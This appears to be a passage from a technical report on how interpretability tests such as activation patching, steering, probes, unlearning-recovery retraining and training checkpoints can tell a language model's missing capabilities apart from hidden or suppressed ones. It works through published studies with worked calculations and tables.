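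A researcher who fits a steering vector to the question itself is guaranteed to succeed. Let u_C and u_S be the rows of the final matrix that produce the logits for "Canberra" and "Sydney". Ignoring the rescaling, adding k(u_C − u_S) to the final state raises the gap between the two logits by k|u_C − u_S|², so a large enough k always puts "Canberra" ahead of "Sydney". The same method can put "Perth" or an unrelated word like "toaster" ahead. The result would be informative only if "Canberra" needed a much smaller push than equally plausible wrong answers, and at the last layer the unmodified logits already show whether it does.

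### Copying a late activation into an earlier layer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known repair that uses only the model's own activations. The study looked at questions that need two facts in sequence, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, before it writes anything.

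They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They dropped any question that a model could still answer with part of it missing (for example, when given only "The spouse of the performer is"), because the model might have used a shortcut. As failures, they studied questions that the model got wrong even though it got each fact right separately.

To see in which layer each fact appeared, Biran and colleagues copied activations into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions. The model then describes whatever the activation represents. When the activations came from early layers at the token "Imagine", the model often described John Lennon. The final answer appeared only in later layers, at the last token of the original prompt. They suspected that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge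 needed to look up his wife.

They tested this by rerunning the prompt with an activation copied from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same token. The earlier layers, which do hold factual knowledge, could then process that later activation. The table shows how many failures this repaired. The column of possible copies counts every pair of a later and an earlier layer.

| Model | Layers | Possible copies | Failed questions | Repaired by copying at "Imagine" | Repaired by copying at the last token |
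|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A question counted as repaired if any attempted copy gave the right answer, so luck may account for some of these repairs. If a researcher tried all 496 copies and each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right name by accident, 39% of the questions would count as repaired. The copies are far from independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and the repair rates don't simply follow the number of possible copies. The 13-billion-parameter model allows more copies than the two smaller Llama models but has the lowest repair rates. The successful copies also cluster in particular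 layers, as expected if extra processing helps.

Biran and colleagues also report that the method kept 100% of the originally correct answers. This result uses the same lenient rule, so a question the model already gets right counts as kept if any one of hundreds of copies leaves the answer correct. A stricter test would choose one pair of layers using half the questions and apply it to the other half. Another test would count how often at least one copy produces a particular wrong name, such as that of another musician's wife.

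The timing evidence differs between models. In Llama 3 8B, intermediate answers such as "Lennon" first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model got the question right and at layer 11.9 when it got it wrong. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, they appeared slightly earlier when the model got the question wrong.

If the explanation is right, these errors are access failures. The model has both facts and can combine such facts on other questions, but it runs out of suitable layers, much like the model that answered "glow sticks" only after more passes through its layers. Nothing needs to suppress the right answer. A competing mechanism may still cause some of the errors. In 33–65% of the failures, the description method produced the right final answer from the last token's activation, although the model had written something else. The right answer may have been present and then lost.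 The description method also runs the activation through the model's layers a second time, so the extra processing could have produced the answer instead.

### Moving an activation to a different prompt

Copying within one prompt can only rescue what the model computed from that prompt. Researchers often want to copy from a prompt where the model succeeds into one where it fails, to find out which component holds the missing operation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether such copies carry an operation at all. The study distinguishes four kinds of evidence about an attention head:

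- *Necessity*: removing the head damages the model's performance on one kind of task.
- *Decodability*: a probe can read from the head's activation which computation the prompt asks for.
- *Same-prompt repair*: after removing the head, the researcher restores its original activation and the damage disappears.
- *Cross-prompt transfer*: copying the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model carry out the first computation.

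Quirke ran these tests on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Qwen's clock-time questions looked the most promising. Removing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of the original value. On every other kind of question, the log probability fell by at most 0.486, which leaves about 62% of the original probability. Restoring the activation of the most important head at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens undid 6%. So the head matters while the model reads the question, which is when you would expect the model to identify the operation.

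The transfer test copied that head's activation from an addition question, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", into a subtraction question, such as "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?". If the head carries the instruction to add, the copy should move the model's answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. The copy raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the copy raised the log probability by 1.338, or about 3.8 times in probability. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head had therefore carried over general context from the other prompt, which could have been mistaken for a transferred operation without the control.

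None of the other heads in the study transferred an operation cleanly either. In Llama, restoring one head used for digit questions repaired all the damage from removing it, but copying it to another prompt changed the score by only 0.001. The complete transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. It included only attention heads, so feed-forward neurons or groups of components could still carry such an operation.

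Same-prompt repair is weak evidence for diagnosing ordinary errors, because the researcher causes the damage and then undoes it by restoring the activation she removed. When a model errs without interference, no undamaged activation exists for that prompt, so any repair has to use one from elsewhere. The relevant test is therefore whether a transferred activation corrects the error.

### A push that repairs 30 errors out of 35

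Steering usually adds one vector, fitted on other questions, to the model's activations on every input. It can fix many errors without adding any information about which answers are right. Suppose a model judges 100 statements, 50 true and 50 false. It calls 45 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones "true", so it gets 45 + 20 = 65 right. A vector that makes the model always answer "false" would fix 30 of the 35 errors, or 86%. It would also make the model misjudge the 45 true statements it had judged correctly, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

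A milder push can produce a real but limited gain. Suppose the model scores each statement internally and says "true" when the score passes a threshold, and that the scores for true and false statements follow normal distributions with equal spread. The rates of 90% and 60% then place the two averages 1.03 standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between them and gives about 70% accuracy.

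| | True statements judged correctly | False statements judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65% |
| Push that always gives "false" | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Best constant push | about 35 of 50 | about 35 of 50 | about 70% |

The best constant push corrects about 15 errors and makes about 10 correct answers wrong. It removes a bias towards "true". That bias is a mild form of competition, because it outweighed information the model had. The push can't raise accuracy above 70%, because it shifts every statement by the same amount. If steering raised accuracy to 90%, it would have to be doing more than shifting a threshold, and the researcher would need to find out whether the extra information came from the model or from the fitted vector.

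### A direction that encodes the verdict

A 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, found a real case of this problem. It used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for the part of an activation that carries a given concept. The method learns a rotation of the activation, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. If it swaps only one coordinate, along a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

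h′ = h + ((s − h)·v) v

where h is the activation in the run being changed and s is the activation in the other run. Everything in h that is perpendicular to v stays the same. The method adjusts v (or several such directions) until the swaps change the model's output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps whose output matches that prediction.

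The ICML study applied the method to three models that judged whether arithmetic was correct. It found a set of directions that looked like an internal marker for "this sum is correct", and intervening on them could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. The study then trained two probes on the same directions and tested them on new examples. The probe predicting whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than chance, while the probe predicting the model's verdict was right every time.

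So the directions encode the verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a researcher who already knows which are wrong can correct them all by reversing them. The result also suggests that the models' verdicts on those examples had little to do with the truth. In the invented example above, someone who could read only the model's verdicts would still judge 65% of the statements correctly.

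The models' verdicts improved when they reasoned in writing first, and the study found that this reasoning bypassed the directions. The models could therefore check arithmetic when they wrote out their reasoning. Steering also produced right answers, but it gave no evidence of that ability.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why such mistakes are hard to notice. If a researcher trains a probe only on cases where the model's prescribed answer is true, the probe could have learned either "true" or "prescribed", because the labels are identical. Only cases where the prescribed answer is false can distinguish the two. In those cases, a probe for the prescribed answer ranks true statements below false ones, so its AUC for truth falls below 0.5. A low AUC doesn't mean the information about truth is gone, because reversing a probe with an AUC of 0.2 gives one with 0.8. Steering vectors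 must also be fitted and tested on data that includes cases where the model is wrong.

### Repairs through a pathway the model does not use

A patch may change the answer in the intended way through a pathway the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for patches along selected directions.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read only the second number, which is always 0, and the model answers "true" only if that number is positive. The model therefore always answers "false". A researcher patches a true statement's activation, (1, 0), into a false statement's, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The formula above gives

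(−1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now positive, and the model answers "true". The direction seems to control the verdict, but the patch created the connection between the number that tracks the truth and the number that affects the answer. In the unpatched model, the number that affects the answer never changes, and the one that tracks the truth has no effect.

Two checks expose the problem. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer at "false", even though copying only the selected direction changes it. Copying each number separately also leaves the answer unchanged. This model is closer to missing a capability than to having competing mechanisms, because it stores the information and could express an answer but has no mechanism that connects the two.

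The patched activation (0, 1) is also one that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this general problem and proposes a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along selected directions can still work in the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, where earlier research had already located the relevant components.

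### Controls for a restoration

Each way a restoration can mislead calls for its own control, and Quirke uses several of these together.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Apply the same intervention to questions the model already answers correctly | A push towards one answer that repairs errors and spoils correct answers |
| Copy from a prompt that asks for the same computation | General context that moves with any copied activation |
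| Copy from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | An activation that carries only the answer |
| Copy a prompt's own activation back into it | Faulty code or an unstable patch |
| Use a random vector of equal length, or one fitted to shuffled labels | Effects that any disturbance or any fitted vector would have |
| Choose the layers and the strength on one set of questions and test on another | Lucky hits among many attempts |

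The random vector is the most common of these controls and one of the easiest to outperform. In an activation with about 4,000 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, with any given direction, so it is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses. Cho and colleagues compared their steering direction with a random one and with the part of that random direction perpendicular to theirs, but by this calculation these two controls are almost the same vector. A vector fitted to shuffled labels is harder to outperform because it tends to point along directions in which the model's activations vary naturally.

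Restored answers should also change with the question, as they did when amplified heads fixed GPT-2 XL's closing parentheses.

### Errors that a probe detects and steering does not repair

Steering can also miss a capability that the model has. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) sampled ten long answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of a set of medical exam questions. Of the model's wrong answers, 31% were to questions on which at least six of the ten samples were right. These errors can't be due to a missing capability, because the model usually answers those questions correctly.

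A probe separated these errors from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 percentage points better than always guessing the larger group (66.7%). A second probe separated them from right answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried to use these signals to repair errors, testing 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors tailored to each type of error changed it by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), and a general vector from wrong answers towards right ones lowered it by 12.1 points. In the conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, but it spoiled between 2 and 3.6 right answers for each wrong one it repaired. As with the push towards "false", answers also drifted towards a single option, here one of five, which ended up with 33–52% of the total.

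Removing the error direction from the activations also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. It corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct answers wrong. In a smaller test, removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The error direction seems to overlap with computation that the model needs for medical reasoning. Liu found that 88% of the tailored vectors' content was common to all types of error, so little of it was specific to the targeted errors.

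To check that the steering code worked, Liu used it to change how often the model refused borderline requests. In the best setting, refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. Steering towards refusal produced more refusals than steering away from it on seven of the 50 requests and fewer on none, which would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. This positive control shows that the code can change behaviour, but it steered layers 26 to 28 at strengths of 2 to 6, while the main medical experiments used mostly layers near the middle and strengths of 0.5 to 3. Changing refusals is also much easier than changing medical answers, since a refusal depends largely on the first few words and a medical answer on hundreds.

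Another weakness is that the main tests used a temperature of 0.1, whereas Liu identified the errors at 0.8. At 0.1 the model already answers most of these questions correctly, so steering had fewer of the targeted errors to repair. Liu reran one method at 0.8 on 300 questions, and the result was worse, with 29 wrong answers corrected and 49 correct answers spoiled. Majority voting over ten samples at 0.8 gained 7.4 points on the full test set, so some of the errors at that temperature could be corrected.

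One intervention did help. Liu trained a small network with an extra non-linear step to adjust each activation according to its content, using the same labels as the fixed vectors. It repaired 140 answers and spoiled 104, a gain of 2.8 points. This suggests that the fixed vectors fell short partly because they added the same correction to every activation. The network can also add more outside information than a fixed vector, because it can learn a separate correction for each region of activations. That would affect the diagnosis of an error of unknown cause, but not of these errors, because resampling had already shown that the model had the capability.

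### A small model with a known search problem

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap in a small model of 3 million parameters that they trained themselves. The model plays a number game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each step and can go back when a line of calculation fails. Because the game is exact, the researchers could label every intermediate state by whether the target was still reachable.

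Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right better than chance early in the solution, and with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. The later result is less surprising, because the steps written by then may already show whether the search has succeeded.

The researchers built steering vectors in three ways: from the probe's weights, from the average difference between right and wrong solutions, and by fitting a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely. They varied the layer, the token position, the strength and the number of heads. In the attention-head tests on 256 new problems, the best settings each repaired 5 answers. One of these settings used the average-difference vector and spoiled 4 other answers, and another used the directly fitted vector and spoiled 3. If each change were equally likely to be a repair or a new error, at least 5 of 8 changes would be repairs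 36% of the time. Steering more often during the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

This result is stronger than a failed attempt with a probe direction because the directly fitted vector was trained to produce the right answer. Its failure therefore can't be explained by the tendency of probes to find directions the model doesn't use. However, the experiment used the same vector for every problem and every set of numbers. A useful correction in this game probably depends on which move is wrong, and a fixed vector can't adjust for that.

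### Whether failed steering shows absence

A failed repair is stronger evidence of a missing capability when the same method succeeds more often on errors where the capability is present. Suppose a method repairs 40% of errors when the capability is present and none when it is missing, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. A failure then raises the probability of a missing capability from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%. If the method repairs nothing even when the capability is present, the probability stays at 50%. Liu's fixed vectors repaired almost none of the errors where resampling had proved the capability was present, so their failure on another medical question would be almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability.

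Faults in the tool can cause such failures. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or a strength too low to change the answer or high enough to disrupt other computation. A direction may also carry readable information without affecting the answer. In Liu's study, the probe's directions and the average-difference directions classified errors about equally well but were clearly different, so good classification did not show which direction to steer along. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) likewise found that methods that separate concepts well in a model's activations don't necessarily let researchers change one concept without affecting others.

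The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. Quirke took a vector that represents a task, averaged from prompts with worked examples, and added it to Qwen's activations. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task unclear, but the rate stayed at 0% on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task. Filling in a missing instruction is easier than overriding an existing one, and repairing an error caused by competition usually requires overriding something. A positive control that uses unclear prompts therefore doesn't show that a method could have repaired such an error.

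Quirke's closest equivalent to a suitable control was a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact internal state for the operation, and steering overrode the written instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control vector. No state that strong formed in the other two runs, so they could not test whether the method would have detected one.

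In Quirke's last experiment, on Qwen, a probe could easily read which operation the model had to perform first in problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. Steering along the probe's direction, 32 times each way, never made the model give the other operation's answer. With 0 successes in 32, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 10.9%. The result rules out a strong effect of that direction at that layer. It doesn't rule out a strong effect elsewhere, since no positive control showed that steering at that layer could change the operation at all, and steering one way barely affected the output.

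A failure to correct an error by steering is useful evidence of a missing capability only if the same method, applied to the same layers of the same model, corrects similar errors where the model is known to have the capability. These control errors should come from questions that the model answers correctly when they are worded differently, so that steering has to overcome a wrong answer there too.

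## Evidence from further training and training checkpoints

Unlike patching and steering, further training changes a model's parameters and can build a mechanism the model never had. So a corrected answer after training is only weak evidence that the model already had the capability, until the researcher tests questions that the training did not cover.

Suppose a model names the largest city instead of the capital for 100 countries. A researcher trains it briefly on the right answers for 80 of them and tests it on the other 20, including Australia. Learning that Turkey's capital is Ankara gives the model no information about Australia's capital. If the model now answers "Canberra", it had probably already stored that fact, and training only made it more likely to use it.

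| Trained items | Untrained items | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve | The model already had the capability |
| Improve | Stay wrong | Training installed the trained answers, and the others are missing or still hidden |
| Stay wrong | Stay wrong | The training was too weak to test anything |

The first reading fails if the trained items help the model infer the untrained ones. Training on the 80 countries could teach the model that the answer is never the largest city. On a four-option multiple-choice question, ruling out the largest city raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

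### Testing whether facts are still in the parameters

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to study unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. They wanted to know whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. Their standard for removal is strict. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization began in 1948. Unlearning has removed it only if the final parameters would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

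I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of parameters after unlearning, and I measures how much one tells you about the other.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a held-out test. They collected facts that were very hard to guess from one another, such as the years of events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on four fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the remaining 157. The retraining used multiple-choice questions, although the unlearning had used plain text. Their score is

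recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

both measured on the untrained facts. They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to other knowledge. Most of the facts had been hidden, not removed.

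Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model scored 80%, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. After correcting both scores for guessing, the model would have recovered about 83% of what it knew.

Two controls make the result convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen them. The model's best accuracy on the untrained birthdays, across six learning rates and six passes through the data, was 31.2%. Selecting the best result could explain much of the excess over the 25% expected by chance, so learning some of the facts helped the model little with the others.

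The second control was a model known to still have the facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, which lowered accuracy to 35%. Retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can find hidden facts when they exist.

Further training did not always recover the unlearned facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning all of its weights and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to chance. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, facts a model learned in a short final phase of training may be easier to remove than facts from its original training.

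Failing to recover the untrained facts is weaker evidence than recovering them. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, so that training on some would not recover the others. This is a bigger concern for ordinary errors than for unlearning, which suppresses all the facts at once. If "Sydney" outweighs "Canberra" because texts mention Sydney so often, training on Turkey's capital may not correct the error. The training settings also matter. Deeb and Roger recovered facts suppressed by an unlearning method designed to resist fine-tuning, but only after searching a wider range of learning rates and training times than usual.

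### How much training is too much

The held-out test works for separate facts but not for skills such as coding, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Practice on some coding problems helps with others, so training that teaches the skill would also improve performance on untrained problems. For skills, the researcher has to consider how much training the improvement required.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability from fine-tuning that teaches one. It notes that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate the two, and proposes an information-based measure instead. A rough calculation shows why information is relevant. The answers to ten four-option questions contain at most 20 bits, enough to pick one rule out of about a million. If training on ten such examples corrects a model's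 answers to thousands of new questions, the model probably already had most or all of the procedure, and the examples only selected it.

At the other extreme, *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a model to reproduce an arbitrary function that could not have appeared in its earlier training. The function had four inputs and four outputs and was defined by about 400 random numbers. The model needed 50,000 examples to learn it, reaching an average R² of 0.92 (1 is perfect prediction), compared with 0.27 for the best linear formula.

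The same experiment shows that a capability can leak through training data that seems unrelated. A second model, trained only on the first model's continuations of words and answers to general instructions, reached an R² of 0.38 on the function. That is only a little better than the linear formula, but none of the training data mentioned the function. Training examples written by a model that has the capability may therefore not be independent of the test.

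The size of the change to the parameters is a less useful guide. LoRA, a common way to keep the change small, restricts the update of each matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA update has only 65,536 adjustable numbers, but that is still far more than a model would need to memorise 628 multiple-choice answers.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that unlearning tests often add information to the model being tested, which makes it hard to tell old knowledge from new. The best safeguard is to give the same training to a model known to lack the capability. If both models improve equally fast, the training taught the capability. If the model under test improves much faster, it already had some relevant knowledge or ability.

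The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch without the relevant data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. Researchers can do it at a smaller scale:

- *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compared how quickly three kinds of model relearned material: a model that unlearning had suppressed, a new model trained to imitate the suppressed one, and a model whose training data had never included the material. The tasks were language and arithmetic, so the method also applies to skills.
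- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made the comparison with Llama 2 and a set of fictitious facts. After three common unlearning methods, the models regained the facts rapidly during fine-tuning. A new method slowed this down, but not to the rate of a model retrained without the facts.

The gap between the two relearning curves is an estimate of how much of the capability the model had kept. For an ordinary error, the second model, which never had the capability, is usually unavailable. A checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before the capability formed could stand in for it, but imperfectly, because it also lacks many other capabilities.

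### What training changes inside the model

A researcher can also check which components training altered. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues did this for entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and end with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Llama 7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions trained further on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

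Prakash and colleagues found that the original model reached 66% accuracy when they kept 72 attention heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages. Some of these heads locate the queried box in the list, others pass on its position, and a third group retrieves the object at that position. Keeping the same 72 heads gave 73% and 72% accuracy in the two arithmetic-trained models, which is 88–89% of the full models' accuracy. Keeping random sets of heads gave at most 1%.

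The paper concludes that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. Its results support a more qualified claim, because the original 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, and the additional heads did the same jobs.

Prakash and colleagues also copied head outputs from the trained models into the original model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the original model's accuracy to the trained models' level, but those outputs already carry the object's identity, so the copy may have supplied the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially, and this is better evidence because the original model still had to fetch the object with its own heads.

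Training clearly improved an existing capability here, but the original model was already far above chance, so the study doesn't show what training does to a model that always fails. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) concluded instead that fine-tuning adds and deletes connections between components, mostly in the middle layers, until they form a new circuit. However, it counted only the connections with the top 5% of importance scores before and after training. Some connections would enter and leave that group whenever the scores shifted, even if the model still solved the task in the same way.

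### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not yet reveal

Checkpoints let researchers see when a capability forms during training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and the others never did.

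Two other methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onward. One exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The other added or subtracted vectors for concepts such as "blue" inside the model, much like steering. Neither worked on earlier checkpoints. This is a strong control, because interventions that could produce the circles on their own should have worked there too.

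Park and colleagues also put the part of the final model that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints. In runs where the final model succeeded, ordinary prompts then worked in checkpoints from about 6,000 steps onward. Training after that point had therefore mostly taught the model to connect the prompt to a capability it already had. In this report's terms, failures between 6,000 and 8,000 steps were access failures. Before 6,000 steps, the capability was probably absent, judging by these methods.

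A model can learn a capability that ordinary prompts still fail to elicit much later in training. Park and colleagues trained an image generator on celebrity photographs that included no women in hats. Interventions on its activations could produce a woman in a hat from about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed to after 2 million. These are small models with a few independent concepts, and it is only a hypothesis that language models develop in the same way.

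Capabilities can also fade during training. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked models that connect images with text. On one measure, a simple kind of fine-tuning temporarily raised the score from about 13.9 to between 15.6 and 17.7. A weak final score therefore doesn't show that a model never learned a capability. If the score peaked earlier, a separate test is needed to find out whether the final model still has the capability.

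### Errors from a mechanism that forms first

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied errors that look like competition but may not be. They tested checkpoints of three Pythia models on sentences that name John twice and for which "Mary" is the right next word. The same kind of sentence revealed backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They then compared the logits of the two names. Early in training, "John" had the higher logit on about two thirds of the prompts. Later, "Mary" had the higher logit on almost every prompt. In the smallest model, general text prediction kept improving while performance on this task got worse.

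This happens because heads that copy names from the prompt form early and favour the name that appears twice, while a head that lowers the repeated name's score develops later. Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts to select the copying heads, then disabled them by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. In another test, when they changed the name that these heads read at John's first mention, the heads favoured the new name, which confirms that the heads copy names.

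The table gives the results at each model's worst checkpoint. The logit gap is negative when the wrong name leads.

| Model | Accuracy | Logit gap | Change with copying heads disabled | Sum | Accuracy with the later head added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32% | −0.753 | +0.804 | +0.05 | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | 29% | −0.702 | +0.285 | −0.42 | 89% |
| Pythia 1B | 36% | −0.543 | +0.381 | −0.16 | 81% |

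Disabling the copying heads would reveal a sound mechanism only if it raised accuracy above chance. Accuracy still below chance would mean that some push towards the wrong name remained. For this test, Dahiya and Blondin report only the change in the logit gap, not accuracy. The sums in the table are rough because the gap and the change come from different prompts, but they suggest that the smallest model ended up near chance and the other two stayed below it. The test therefore gives no clear sign of a sound mechanism.

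Two other accuracy gains are inconclusive. Replacing the second "John" with a third name raised the smallest model's accuracy from 31% to 50%. But after "Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", either name is a reasonable answer, so even a perfect model would have no reason to prefer "Mary". In a larger Pythia model, replacing the outputs of several early feed-forward blocks with outputs from sentences without repetition raised accuracy from 30% to 60%, but replacing them with averages raised it only to 47%.

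The tests on the later head point to a missing capability. At the smallest model's worst checkpoint, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 93% at the end of training. Multiplying its output by 16 raised accuracy only from 32% to 36%, so the head was not a weak version of the final mechanism. Copying its final parameters into the early model raised accuracy to 69%, and the larger models gained more. As a control, Dahiya and Blondin copied the final parameters of eight random heads, which closed at most 11% of the distance to the final logit gap, compared with 35–68% for the one suppressing head.

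Dahiya and Blondin describe the early errors as an imbalance between two computations. But the second computation was almost inactive, and repairing the errors meant importing parameters that the model had not yet learned. Under the definitions used here, these errors fit absent capability better than pathway competition, even though the models did much worse than chance. Accuracy below chance is evidence of a mechanism that favors wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model also has a working mechanism for the right ones.

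Very small models can show the same pattern. Dahiya and Blondin trained some on sequences of three symbols. In 90–98% of the examples, the right answer was the third symbol. In the rest, the third symbol repeated the first and the right answer was the second. In all ten training runs, accuracy on these rarer examples fell below chance at some point, because a model that has learned only the common rule always answers them with the third symbol.

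## The reversal curse as a test of absence

The early Pythia checkpoints failed because a mechanism had not formed yet. The reversal curse may also come from a missing mechanism, but in models that have finished training. A model that learns "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" can often say what she directed (the forward question) but not who directed that work (the reverse question).

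A wrong answer to the reverse question can have several causes. The model may never have stored the fact, in which case it should fail the forward question too. It may have stored a link from the name to the work but have no mechanism for getting from the work back to the name, which would be a missing capability. Or it may have such a mechanism, but the mechanism stays inactive (access failure) or is overridden by another one (competition).

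### Facts about invented people

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on short sentences about fictitious celebrities, which let them control what the models had learned. Thirty people always appeared with the name first, as in the sentence about Barrington. Another 30 always appeared with the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A third group appeared in both orders, so the models had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

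| Order in training | Questions in the trained order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. The 96.7% shows that the model had stored nearly all of the description-first facts.

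An accuracy of zero could still hide a weak mechanism that loses to a rival. The models had practised producing the names of the description-first people, for example, and might have preferred those names to any others. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. This comparison is useful because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A rival that raises some third name makes both of the compared names less likely by the same factor, and so cannot hide an advantage of one over the other. (Names take several tokens, and the argument is exact only for the first.)

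They found no advantage for the right name. In 11 of 12 training runs it was less likely than the random one, by at most about 1 in log-probability, and in the other run it was ahead by 0.3. None of the differences was statistically significant. If these models had contained a sound mechanism that contributed +3, like the one in the first section's example, the right name should have led by about 3. To hide such a mechanism, a competing one would have had to lower the log-probability of the right name in particular.

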